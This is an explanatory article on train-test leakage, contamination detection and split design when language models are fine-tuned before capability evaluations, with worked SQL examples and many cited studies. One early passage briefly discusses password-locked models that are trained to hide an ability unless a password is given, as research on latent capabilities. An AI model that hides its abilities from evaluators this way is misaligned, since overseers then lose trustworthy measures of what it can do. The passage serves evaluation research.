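# Train-test leakage and split design when fine-tuning on evaluation tasks

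## What is a score after fine-tuning on evaluation tasks meant to show?

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, after which it can continue almost any passage. Fine-tuning is a much shorter stage of further training that uses a much smaller set of examples to push the model toward one kind of output, such as working computer code or answers to chemistry questions. Developers usually fine-tune to make a better product. Evaluators sometimes do it to estimate what a model can do once somebody has tried hard to get the best out of it. They train the model on tasks like those in a test, then give it the test and use the score as their estimate.

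Much of this testing is for dangerous capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among large AI developers, describes tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous AI research. Developers use the results to make decisions about release and safeguards. They may release a dangerous model if its score is too low, or hold back a harmless one if its score is too high.

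### Demonstrations and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the demonstrated answers more probable. In symbols, it minimises the average of −log p(y|x), where x is a prompt, y is the demonstrated answer and p(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x.

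Reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations. The model generates its own attempts, a grader (a person, an answer key or a program that runs the code) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Many set-ups also penalise moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. A large β keeps the model close to where it started.

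Knowing whether a model was trained with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning is not enough to tell whether training added a new capability. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that it is too coarse to say that supervised fine-tuning only brings out what a model has while reinforcement learning creates something new. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from a stronger model can teach a weaker model behaviour it would never have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning under a strong penalty mostly increases the frequency of outputs the model already produced occasionally.

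### Why evaluators do not stop at prompting

The easiest way to test whether a model can do a task is to ask it to, but a model may have an ability and not show it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) studies models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. It distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary.

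A latent capability is an ability that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. Elicitation is any procedure, such as prompting, tool use or fine-tuning, that aims to make a model show an ability it already has. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability only if some prompt could bring it out. This narrower definition excludes abilities that would appear only after a little fine-tuning, which also matter when an outsider can train the model.

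There is decent evidence that latent capabilities are common. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have drawn them out of models in many cases, sometimes long after release. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, though the techniques it lists are prompts, tools and scaffolds (programs that run the model through a task step by step) rather than fine-tuning. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. A hundred parameters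 seem too few to store a new skill, but they could well be enough to make the model use one it already had.

Evaluators also fine-tune models because other people will. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with the hardware can train it further. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore says that a serious risk test of such a model has to include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the European Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) says that signatories to the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match what potential misusers could do, and it lists fine-tuning among the example measures.

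Another use of fine-tuning is to compare models more fairly. One model may outscore another merely because its developer trained it on more material resembling the test, so some researchers train every model on the same tasks before comparing them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports this aim but finds a weakness in using supervised fine-tuning for it. On reasoning tasks, the same base model can get substantially different scores depending on which training set the evaluator picks. It therefore makes little sense to report a model's score after fine-tuning without naming the training set.

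### What the model can do, and what someone could make it do

A score after fine-tuning may be meant to show either what the model can already do or what somebody could make it do with a given amount of training. Writers on elicitation often don't distinguish between these, partly because "elicitation" commonly refers to both.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* makes a related distinction based on the purpose of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying the model or interacting with it. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model might do on its own in deployment, if something in its inputs triggers behaviour that it did not show in the test. If the evaluator's training teaches the model a new skill, this inflates a generalization-bounding estimate, because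 the deployed model will not have had that training, but it is not an error in a human-bounding estimate, because an adversary could teach the skill too.

What an adversary could achieve by fine-tuning a model depends on the resources the adversary is assumed to have. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers, who worked at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss on biology and cybersecurity tasks before the company published the model's parameters. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o3 on one biology test, by a single point, and scored lower on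 the others. OpenAI concluded that even this version stayed below the level it calls High, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

Wallace and colleagues attribute gpt-oss's gains in biology partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to increased ability. On one test, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, and after training it exceeded the expert human baseline. For their purpose, it hardly mattered how much each effect contributed, since an attacker benefits from both. Someone who wanted to know what gpt-oss could do before that training would have to separate the two effects.

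*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why the distinction also matters in practice. People with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a latent ability, whereas the barrier is higher and more predictable if the ability has to be taught. *Bits That Count*, which applies their measure in experiments, reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to comparable performance, and that in some cases a single training example is enough to elicit much of what the model can do.

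### Four parts of one gain

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 30% of a 200-question chemistry test correctly. An evaluator fine-tunes it on similar questions, and it then answers 62% correctly. What caused the 32-point gain?

Some of the gain after fine-tuning may come from ability the model already had but didn't show. For example, it may have known the chemistry but refused to answer, stopped too early, or answered in a form the grader rejected. Some may come from new ability, if the training examples contained a method the model lacked. The model may also have learned an artifact, which is a regularity in the benchmark that predicts the right answer without the tested ability, such as the longest option usually being correct. Finally, there may be leakage, which is information in the training data that helps on specific test items without the ability the test is supposed to measure.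 For example, the training data may have contained some of the test questions or close variants of them, so that the model had in effect seen the answers.

Here are three models that all rise from 30% to 62%, with made-up breakdowns.

| Percentage points | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Ability brought out | 24 | 4 | 6 |
| Ability taught | 4 | 22 | 4 |
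| Learned quirks | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Leaked answers | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Score after fine-tuning | 62 | 62 | 62 |

If the starting score is uncontaminated, adding the ability that training brought out gives what each model could already do: 54% for A, 34% for B and 36% for C. Including the ability that training taught raises these figures to 58%, 56% and 40%, which is what this amount of training could make each model do. A well-equipped attacker could therefore get nearly the same ability from Models A and B, although they were far apart before training. Model C's gain is mostly illusory on either measure, because training a model to recognise exam questions gives an attacker nothing that works outside the exam.

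In practice, the gain doesn't divide this neatly. A model may solve one question by combining a partly taught method with a partly learned quirk, and fine-tuning can damage some abilities while it improves others, so the 32 points are a net figure. Points gained from answer format are particularly hard to classify. Donoway and colleagues observe that a model learns the required form of an answer quickly but needs more data to get the content right. If the model already had the right answers and only the form was wrong, the recovered points count as ability brought out. Yet they may vanish on a test that requires another form, much as points from a quirk would.

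A model's score can double after fine-tuning even if the model gives no new answers. In Li and Liu's account of penalised reinforcement learning, the best solution under the penalty multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(R/β), where R is the reward, and rescales. Suppose a model answers every question correctly on 30% of its attempts, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 0.75. Reweighting the answers the model already gives raises its score from 30% to about 62%. If the model had instead always answered 60 of 200 questions correctly and never the other 140, it would also have started at 30%, but reweighting could not have raised its score.

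Training records are no better a guide than the score. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that when the training data overlap the benchmark, the loss falls, accuracy rises and no anomaly appears, just as in genuine learning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) raises the same problem with close paraphrases of test problems, which make it hard to tell a gain in capability from memorisation. Evaluators have to look beyond the score, and a good first step is to compare the training tasks with the test tasks.

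### Items, families and the three sets

An item is one test question or task with its own score, such as "Priya buys 7 notebooks at 3 euros each and pays with a 50-euro note; how much change does she get?" A template is a fixed pattern from which a test-maker can produce hundreds of items, such as this question with the name, goods and numbers left blank. A task family is a group of items that share a template, a source, an environment or a solution method. For example, a family might contain every problem solved by multiplying and then subtracting. A domain is a subject area or kind of work that contains many families, such as school arithmetic or cybersecurity.

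These levels describe how close training came to the test. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) distinguishes training on related tasks from training on the evaluation questions themselves. A model that has practised other shopping problems has had related training, while one that has practised the problem about Priya's notebooks has seen the test item. The same sum about Tom's pencils falls between the two, and whether it counts as practice or as a leak depends on what the evaluator wants the score to show.

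A careful evaluator divides the available tasks into three sets. The model learns from the training set. The evaluator uses the validation set to choose settings and to pick among checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different moments in training. The test set supplies the final score and should not influence any earlier choice. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, lists test set reuse among the things that confound comparisons and recommends keeping tuning separate from testing. If ten checkpoints are equally good, one will still score highest on the 200 test questions by luck, and an evaluator who picks it by that score will overstate its ability.

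Wallace and colleagues used this arrangement in their cybersecurity work. Their tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string. They trained on the high-school, collegiate and uncategorised challenges, used a separate public benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional challenges for the final evaluation. They also dropped a few Cybench challenges that overlapped with their other sets.

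How different the training and test tasks should be is harder to decide, because a split can make the score too high or too low. If the tasks are too similar, leaks and newly taught skills inflate the score. Training on tasks that are too different may fail to bring out an ability the model has, and the evaluator will wrongly conclude that the model lacks it. METR's *Resources*, which include guidelines for elicitation, acknowledge that the procedure may understate or overstate what a model can do.

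## In what ways can a training item give away a test item, and how much does it raise the score?

It is easier to judge how similar is too similar with an example in hand. Suppose an evaluator wants to measure how well a model writes database queries. The test has 200 questions in ordinary English, each about a database whose table and column names the model can see. The model has to answer with a query in SQL, the standard language for getting information out of databases. A program then runs the query and compares the result with the correct one. One test question is about a table of hotels: "How many hotels in Lisbon have more than 50 rooms?" A correct answer is

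`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM hotels WHERE city = 'Lisbon' AND rooms > 50`

which counts the rows of the table that meet both conditions.

Before the test, the evaluator fine-tunes the model on several thousand questions paired with correct queries. Any of these six could be among them.

| Kind of training item | Training question | How its query differs from the test query |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | How many hotels in Lisbon have more than 50 rooms? | Not at all |
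| Near-duplicate | How many hotels in Lisbon have over 50 rooms? | Not at all |
| Paraphrase | Count the places to stay in Lisbon whose room total exceeds fifty. | Not at all |
| Template sibling | How many hotels in Porto have more than 120 rooms? | Other city, other number |
| Same pattern, other database | How many employees in Sales earn more than 40,000 euros? | Other table, columns and values |
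| Same skill only | Which airline had the most delayed flights in March? | Almost entirely: it groups and sorts |

A model that has memorised the query for the exact copy, the near-duplicate or the paraphrase can repeat it in the test. Memorising the Porto query isn't enough, because it returns the wrong number for Lisbon. But a model trained on template siblings has already learned the table, the column names and how to combine the two conditions, so it only needs to swap in a city and a number. The employee question helps less, because the model still has to find the right table and columns for hotels. The airline question only gives practice in SQL.

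These kinds of leakage overlap. The Porto question differs from the test question by a name and a number, so it could also be called a near-duplicate. Calling it a template sibling also tells the reader that both questions came from one pattern, which probably produced many more.

### Where leakage ends and learning begins

Most papers call leakage "contamination". *FictionalQA* (2025) informally defines it as test samples, or "other information about the test set", getting into training in a way that inflates the score. The exact copy of the Lisbon question is clearly leakage, since a model could reproduce the query without being able to read a table, and the airline question clearly isn't. Whether the items in between count as leakage depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

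The Porto question is fair practice if a hotel chain wants a model to answer its managers' routine questions about this one table, because managers will keep asking questions of that form. But if the evaluator wants to know whether the model can query unfamiliar databases, the question shows the model most of what it should have to work out itself.

Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, makes the same point about software tools. A tool that suggests the next word of a program should get no credit for predicting duplicated code, because programmers copy and paste passages instead of retyping them. A tool that restores readable names in deliberately obscured programs will often be run on copies of well-known libraries, so its test should include duplicates.

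It is even harder to say what counts as a leak when the questions are factual. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, asks what meat goes into a traditional Reuben sandwich. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found a training set containing a passage about the sandwich that mentioned corned beef, the correct answer, followed by the same question. They count this as a leak. But a model can only learn such a fact from text, and a test of general knowledge is supposed to reward that learning. The only problem with the passage seems to be that somebody attached the test question to it.

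Yang and colleagues leave open whether a training problem gives away a test problem that has the same structure but different names and numbers. In a test problem from GSM-8K, a set of school maths exercises, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In a training problem from the same set, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both ask for the sum of the other two people's present ages, which is 50 for Emil and 47 for Diane. Yang and colleagues worry that a model trained on such problems memorises the solution and does poorly on problems that don't fit the pattern. One could answer that pupils learning school maths are also expected to apply a known method to new numbers.

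In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) propose a functional definition of duplication. A training item duplicates a test item, whatever its wording, if the two share the same algorithmic core or logical structure, so that learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. To apply this definition to real data, they had language models judge pairs of items, with instructions to count a pair if the training item posed the same task, posed a broader task that includes it, or supplied the insight that the test item requires.

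By this definition, the Porto question duplicates the Lisbon question. Whether the employee question does too depends on the model. A model that can easily read unfamiliar tables needs only the query pattern, which the employee question supplies. A weaker model could learn the employee query and still fail on a question about hotels.

The functional definition also has no obvious limit. Learning everything in a good SQL course would be enough to solve every question in the test, but nobody would call the course a leak. Single items raise a similar problem. Yang and colleagues found that CodeAlpaca, a training set of 20,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, contained rephrasings of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test. One of these asks for the sum of all numbers from 1 to n. It is a duplicate by the functional definition, but it is such a common beginner's exercise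 that it could have ended up in CodeAlpaca without any connection to HumanEval.

Spiesberger and colleagues also discuss the objection that developers may not need models that can handle tasks unlike their training data if they can put all common tasks into that data. They accept this as a possible aim, but reply that developers should then acknowledge that they have given up the separation between training and test that test scores are usually assumed to reflect. They add that interpolating between known examples, even perfectly, may not be as good in practice as coping with something new. This reply seems right for an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities, because the people who would misuse a model won't restrict themselves to tasks from its training set.

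### Leaks through a shared source or an inference

A training item can also give away a test item that it doesn't resemble. If questions in the database test came from the hotel database's manual, and the training data include that manual, the model may have seen the query in a worked example. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) list other sources of leakage that can remain after the original questions are removed, including fragments of solutions, discussions of a problem, and training examples that another model produced (*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*).

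Training and test items often come from the same code repository. One project often contains several versions of the same file, so a random split by file is likely to put versions in both the training and test sets. In Java-Large, a collection of about 1.9 million files, Allamanis estimated that 24.1% of test files would have a duplicate in the training set after a random split by file. When the split kept each project's files together, the share was 8.9%.

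Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, found a less obvious form of leakage in tests where a model judges whether code has a security flaw. One commit (a saved batch of code changes) often repairs the same flaw in several functions in the same way, and a random split can put some of these functions in the training set and others in the test. It can also put the repaired version of a function in training and the older, flawed version in the test, which Ding and colleagues call time travel. A model that has seen the repair might then infer the flaw from the repair's absence.

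Inference can leak answers in the database test too. If the training data include query results as well as queries, a model could learn from them that Lisbon has 24 hotels, of which 10 have 50 rooms or fewer. It could then infer that 14 have more than 50 rooms and answer a test question about that number with `SELECT 14`. The grader would accept this query, which never reads the table, because it only compares results. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) gives a real pair of questions that takes some inference to connect, both with the answer Lindisfarne. One asks on which North Sea island both St Aidan and St Cuthbert lived. The other asks on which English island St Aidan founded a monastery, and mentions that a 1970s folk-rock band had the same name as the island.

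A leak may include only the question. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) pretrained small GPT-2 models from scratch, one with the test texts in its training data, another with the texts, prompts and correct answers, and a third with neither. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the score was 9.1 without a leak, 9.8 with the texts alone and 11.5 with the prompts and answers as well. On a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, the texts alone helped more than the texts with prompts and answers. Accuracy was 48.3% without a leak, 54.9% with the texts alone and 51.0% with the prompts and answers as well. These models were tiny and did badly on everything, so the direction of the differences matters more than their size.

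A leak in supervised fine-tuning is normally the worse kind, because each demonstration pairs a question with its answer. In reinforcement learning, a leaked question comes without a written answer, but the grader rewards the model for producing the right one, and over enough attempts this can teach the model the answer just as well.

### From leaked items to points

How much a leak raises the score depends on how many test items leaked and how much the leak helped on each. Let p be the share of test items that leaked and a the model's accuracy on them. Let b be the accuracy the model would have had on those same items without the leak, and r its accuracy on all the other items. The measured score is a weighted average:

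score = p·a + (1 − p)·r

Without the leak it would have been

p·b + (1 − p)·r

The other items contribute the same amount to both, so they cancel when one subtracts the second line from the first:

inflation = p·(a − b)

Suppose 20% of the test items leaked, and the model gets 90% of them right when it would otherwise have got 50%. The leak raises the overall score by 0.2 × 40, or 8 percentage points. In the 200-question database test, the model would answer 36 of the 40 leaked questions correctly instead of 20, and those 16 extra correct answers are 8% of 200.

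Inflation therefore can't exceed p, the share of test items that leaked. If 3% of a test leaked, the leak added at most three percentage points to the score, even if the model would otherwise have got all of those items wrong.

Nobody has observed b, the accuracy the model would have had on the leaked items without the leak. A common shortcut is to remove the leaked items from the test and see how far the score falls, which in effect replaces b with r, the accuracy on the other items. This works only if the leaked items are about as hard as the rest, and often they aren't, because easy and popular questions are more likely to turn up in many places. Suppose the model gets 90% of the leaked questions right, would have got 70% of them right without the leak, and gets 45% of the others. If 20% of the test leaked, the true inflation is 0.2 × (90 − 70), or 4 points. But removing the leaked items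 lowers the score from 54% to 45%, so the shortcut gives 9 points.

The error can also go the other way. *IronLLM* (2026), a developer's report on a small language model, compares scores on original and cleaned versions of the major benchmarks it used. Most scores differ by no more than 2.5 points, and several rise slightly after cleaning. A rise means the model did worse on the removed items than on the rest. That would be odd if the leak had helped much, unless the removed items were unusually hard. The comparison covers only the leaks that the developer's search found.

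An evaluator who does the fine-tuning can measure b directly by removing the suspect items from the training set, retraining the model from the same starting point and giving it the same test. The difference between the two models' scores on the leaked questions is then a − b, apart from chance variation between training runs. This requires a second training run, which is practical for fine-tuning but usually not for pretraining.

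Duplicates within the test also distort the score, even if nothing has leaked from training. Allamanis writes the average score as (1 − d)·f̄ + d·β, where d is the share of the data made up of surplus copies, f̄ is the average when each distinct file counts once, and β is the average over the surplus copies. If ten siblings of the Lisbon question are in the test, the model's performance on that template counts ten times.

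The inflation formula assumes that a leak doesn't change r, the accuracy on all other items, but sometimes it does. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on duplicates of some items can raise the score on other items of the same benchmark. Allamanis, by contrast, found that models trained on data full of duplicates usually did slightly worse on duplicate-free tests than models trained on cleaned data, perhaps because the copies took up some of their capacity.

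### What the overlap studies measured

Lewis and colleagues studied three then-standard sets of factual questions, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. All three were split randomly into training and test, and none contained exact duplicates. For each of 1,000 test questions per set, annotators read up to 50 training questions with similar answers and marked any that asked the same thing. They found a match for between 27.5% and 33.6% of the test questions. Of 100 matching pairs examined more closely, 81 differed by only one or two words. Between 58% and 72% of test questions shared at least their answer with some training question.

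The table applies the inflation formula to three models' results on Natural Questions, where 32.5% of the test questions had a match. Fusion-in-Decoder looks up passages in Wikipedia before it answers, while T5-11B and BART answer from their parameters alone. Lewis and colleagues measured the scores in the first two columns. The last two columns are rough calculations from those scores, assuming that the repeated questions would otherwise have been as hard as the others.

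| Model | Whole test (%) | Repeated questions (%) | Other questions (%) | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | about 42 | about 10 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | about 17 | about 20 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | about 7 | about 20 |

The assumption is probably too harsh, because questions that people ask repeatedly tend to concern well-known things, but it would have to be very wrong for BART to look good. When neither the question nor its answer had appeared in training, BART got 0.8% right. Lewis and colleagues also tried a program that finds the most similar training question and returns its answer. It scored 26.7% on the full test set, slightly more than BART. The models they tested were less capable than today's, but their finding about random splits doesn't depend on the model, because if question writers repeat themselves, a random split will put the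 repeats in both the training and test sets.

Leakage can also distort comparisons between models. In the table, Fusion-in-Decoder leads BART by 25 points on the whole test but by about 35 on the questions without a match.

Allamanis had measured something similar in code two years earlier, by testing the same trained models with and without the test files that had duplicates in training. The accuracy of JsNice, a system that guesses variable names, fell from 55.0% to 34.4% without the duplicates. The accuracy of a simple model that predicts the next word of a program fell from 55.1% to 49.1% overall, and from 17.7% to 8.6% on names that programmers make up. Such names are hard to guess but easy to memorize, so a copy in the training set makes a larger difference to them than to brackets and keywords, which a model can guess without having seen the file.

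Ding and colleagues found that four common datasets for detecting security flaws had test functions that also appeared in training, identical except for formatting. These copies made up 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in CVEfixes, 12.7% in BigVul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in CodeXGLUE. The researchers then built a new dataset, PrimeVul, in which they removed copies, improved the labels and split the data by date. The oldest 80% of the functions went into training, the next 10% into validation and the newest 10% into the test set, and functions from the same commit stayed in the same split.

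Ding and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder2, a coding model with seven billion parameters, on BigVul. Its F1 score was 68.3 on BigVul and 3.1 on PrimeVul. When they fine-tuned it on PrimeVul instead, it scored 18.1 on PrimeVul. F1 combines the share of flagged functions that are flawed with the share of flawed functions that the model flags.

Copies alone can't explain the whole drop. If 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test are copies, recognising them can raise the share of flawed functions that the model finds by at most 12.7 points. Some copies may even have lowered the score, because BigVul contains identical functions with contradictory labels. Shared commits and time travel also leak information, but Ding and colleagues didn't measure how much they added. The accuracy of the labels and the share of flawed functions also changed between the tests. Only about a quarter of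 the functions that BigVul labels vulnerable really are, against roughly nine in ten for PrimeVul, and flawed functions are much rarer in PrimeVul, at about one for every 32 harmless ones. The fall to 3.1 is good evidence that BigVul scores were misleading, but we can't tell from it how much of the error came from leaks.

Researchers still use PrimeVul, partly because it is split by date. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) uses it as the common test for systems that look up known flaws in a knowledge base when examining new code. Test answers can leak into such systems without any training if the knowledge base contains them. *VulInstruct* (2025) guards against this by filling part of its knowledge base with 1,338 pairs of flawed and repaired functions, all made public before the cutoff date of PrimeVul's test.

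### What happens when researchers leak a test on purpose

Overlap studies can only estimate what a model would have scored without the leak. Experiments that deliberately leak test items can measure the effect more directly, because they can compare the model with one that didn't see the items. Yang and colleagues had a language model rephrase whole test sets, checked that the rephrased sets no longer shared long strings of text with the originals, and fine-tuned Llama 2 and CodeLlama on them. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter models.

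| Test and training data | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-8K, rephrased | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| MMLU, questions and options rephrased | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| HumanEval, rephrased in Python | 36.0 | 81.1 |
| HumanEval, translated into C | 36.0 | 48.2 |

For comparison, GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval at the time. Training on the original test items gave 100% on all three tests, so rephrasing reduces the leak but doesn't stop it. The result for C suggests the effect shrinks as the wording of the training items becomes less like the test's. In the running example, the evaluator would be training on the right query written in another database language.

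These figures are close to a worst case, because every test item leaked (p = 1) and, in the MMLU experiment, the models were trained on the rephrased items 16 times. For MMLU and GSM-8K, the starting model had five worked examples in its prompt, while the trained model had none. The GSM-8K experiment also didn't include a model trained on the same number of unrelated maths problems, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from ordinary learning.

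*CLEAN-EVAL* (2023) reports the reverse experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on the original test items and then tested it on paraphrases. On AG News, which involves sorting news stories by topic, the model got 54.0% of the original items and 51.3% of the paraphrases right, while a model trained on a different part of the data got 31.7%. Nearly all of the gain therefore remained after rewording. On QNLI, which involves deciding whether a sentence answers a question, the gain disappeared. The model trained on the test items scored 98.0% on the originals but 79.0% on the paraphrases, compared with 85.7% for the model trained on other data. It may have memorised only the wording of the QNLI items, but the paraphrases may also have been harder or slightly wrong. Whether a paraphrase leaks as much as a copy varies from task to task.

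Leakage also raises the scores of newer models, though by less in more realistic training mixtures. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One was trained on 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. The other was trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of every item in the six benchmarks, and averaged 53.3%. This 10.8-point gain is about a third of the 31 points that the larger Llama 2 gained when Yang and colleagues trained it on MMLU with questions and options rephrased in English. The comparison is loose because the models and tests differ, but one likely reason for the smaller gain is that Qwen's training set contained far fewer repetitions of the test and a great deal of other material.

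### Why repetition, epochs and model size matter

Each time a model trains on an item, it becomes slightly more likely to give the demonstrated answer, though training on other items may then lower that probability again. An item that appears once in a huge body of text has a small effect, and one that appears many times, or near the end of training, has a larger one. Ten epochs, or passes through the training set, expose the model to each leaked item ten times even if the set contains a single copy.

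*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) measures the score and loss of dozens of models pretrained on text that included varying numbers of copies of MATH, a test of competition mathematics. Loss is low when the model gives the correct text a high probability. The paper estimates that a single copy of the test lowers the loss on it below what unlimited training on clean text could reach. The score improved sharply only at around 100 copies.

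The delay is probably because MATH solutions are long and the model has to write them out. If it has a 99% chance of getting each of 100 steps right, it will get all of them right only 37% of the time. So a leak can clearly affect the model's probabilities well before it changes the score. A multiple-choice question, where the model only has to prefer one letter to three others, should need fewer repetitions.

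More copies of the test data don't always raise the score. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, scores on three of the four tests rose until the test data had appeared about ten times and then declined, and with 20 copies some were lower than without any leak. But the model had only 124 million parameters, and the 2026 experiments on MATH showed no such decline, so it is probably unwise to count on one.

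*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) finds that the effect of a leak can also fade as training continues, at least for exact copies of individual benchmark questions placed at random points in the pretraining text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the test with the same questions and confirms that the effect grows with the number of copies. For questions that appeared 144 times, the effect was still statistically significant after the model had trained on further text totaling about five times the amount a common rule recommends for a model of its size. Strangely, the effect was also significant for the questions with the fewest copies, but not for those with intermediate numbers. The researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed in difficulty, a problem that also makes b hard to estimate.

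A larger model has more room to store individual items. Allamanis tested next-word models of different sizes and found that the gap between scores with and without duplicates widened as the model grew. In the MATH experiments, larger models also gained more from the same number of copies. But a larger model will often have solved more of the leaked items anyway, which raises b and leaves less for the leak to add. Yang and colleagues' results show both effects. Training on rephrased Python problems raised the smaller CodeLlama's score by 35 points and the larger one's by 45. On GSM-8K, the smaller Llama 2 gained 72 points and the larger one 67, because the larger model started higher and came close to a perfect score.

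All this makes leakage more dangerous in fine-tuning than in pretraining. If the evaluator fine-tunes the model for ten epochs on 5,000 examples, the Lisbon question is one example in 5,000 and the model sees it ten times. In pretraining, it would be a single line among trillions of words. The test also comes right after fine-tuning, so there is no further training in which the model could forget the question. An evaluator who looks for leaks after one or two epochs may miss them. In one of the models that Spiesberger and colleagues trained, an effect on items without duplicates was absent after five epochs but clear after ten.

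## How are leaked items found, and what do the searches miss?

With 5,000 training items and 200 test items, the evaluator in the database example has a million pairs to compare, which is too many to read but easy for a computer to search. Most published search methods address the harder problem of finding test items in trillions of words of pretraining text. Li and Flanigan (2024) point out in *Task Contamination* that searches of training data have high precision but low recall. A hit is close to proof of leakage, but a search can miss items that appear in another format or wording, so finding no hits proves little. They also checked training data by hand, but could do so only for two small fine-tuning sets.

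### Exact matches

Exact matching starts with normalisation, in which a program converts all text to lower case, strips punctuation and reduces every run of spaces to one. The Lisbon question becomes "how many hotels in lisbon have more than 50 rooms", and the program looks for that string among the training questions. It finds the exact copy, even if somebody typed it in capitals, but none of the other five training questions.

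Too much normalisation can create false matches. In an example from the textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items*, deleting all spaces makes a sentence about a plane ready for "touch down" share the string "touchdown" with one about a quarterback scoring.

Comparing the answers as well as the questions helps find leaked items. The near-duplicate and the paraphrase have the same SQL query as the test item, so an exact match on queries finds both. Catching a paraphrase this way takes very little compute, but it only works if the answers are long and specific. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which searches huge text collections for test items, compares the questions because an answer may be just a number or a multiple-choice option. Matching queries also fails if the training query lists the two conditions in the opposite order, because the string is different even though the query selects the same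 rows.

Short texts can match by accident. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) describes a search for leaked theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. The search replaces each theorem's name with a neutral one, so that renamed copies still match. If a statement has fewer than 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer than 80 characters, the search confirms a match automatically only when the raw statements are identical. Across formal and informal problems, it found 29 of 2,137 test problems in the training data.

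### Shared runs of words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. An n-gram search lists every n-gram in the test and flags each training text that contains any of them.

The near-duplicate of the Lisbon question shares six consecutive words with it ("how many hotels in lisbon have"), so a 5-gram search finds it but an 8-gram search doesn't. The Porto question shares four consecutive words, so only 4-grams or shorter find it, and these would also match every other training question that starts with "how many hotels in". The paraphrase shares two consecutive words with the test question, "in lisbon". The employee question also shares two, "how many", so no choice of n finds the paraphrase without also flagging the employee question.

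Many developers use 13-grams, which suit long documents. The Lisbon question has only ten words, so a 13-gram search of the questions alone would miss even an exact copy. The question and its query together have 22 words when split at the spaces. A search of the joined text finds the near-duplicate, which shares a run of 14 words with the original, but misses the paraphrase, which shares only the 12 words of the query.

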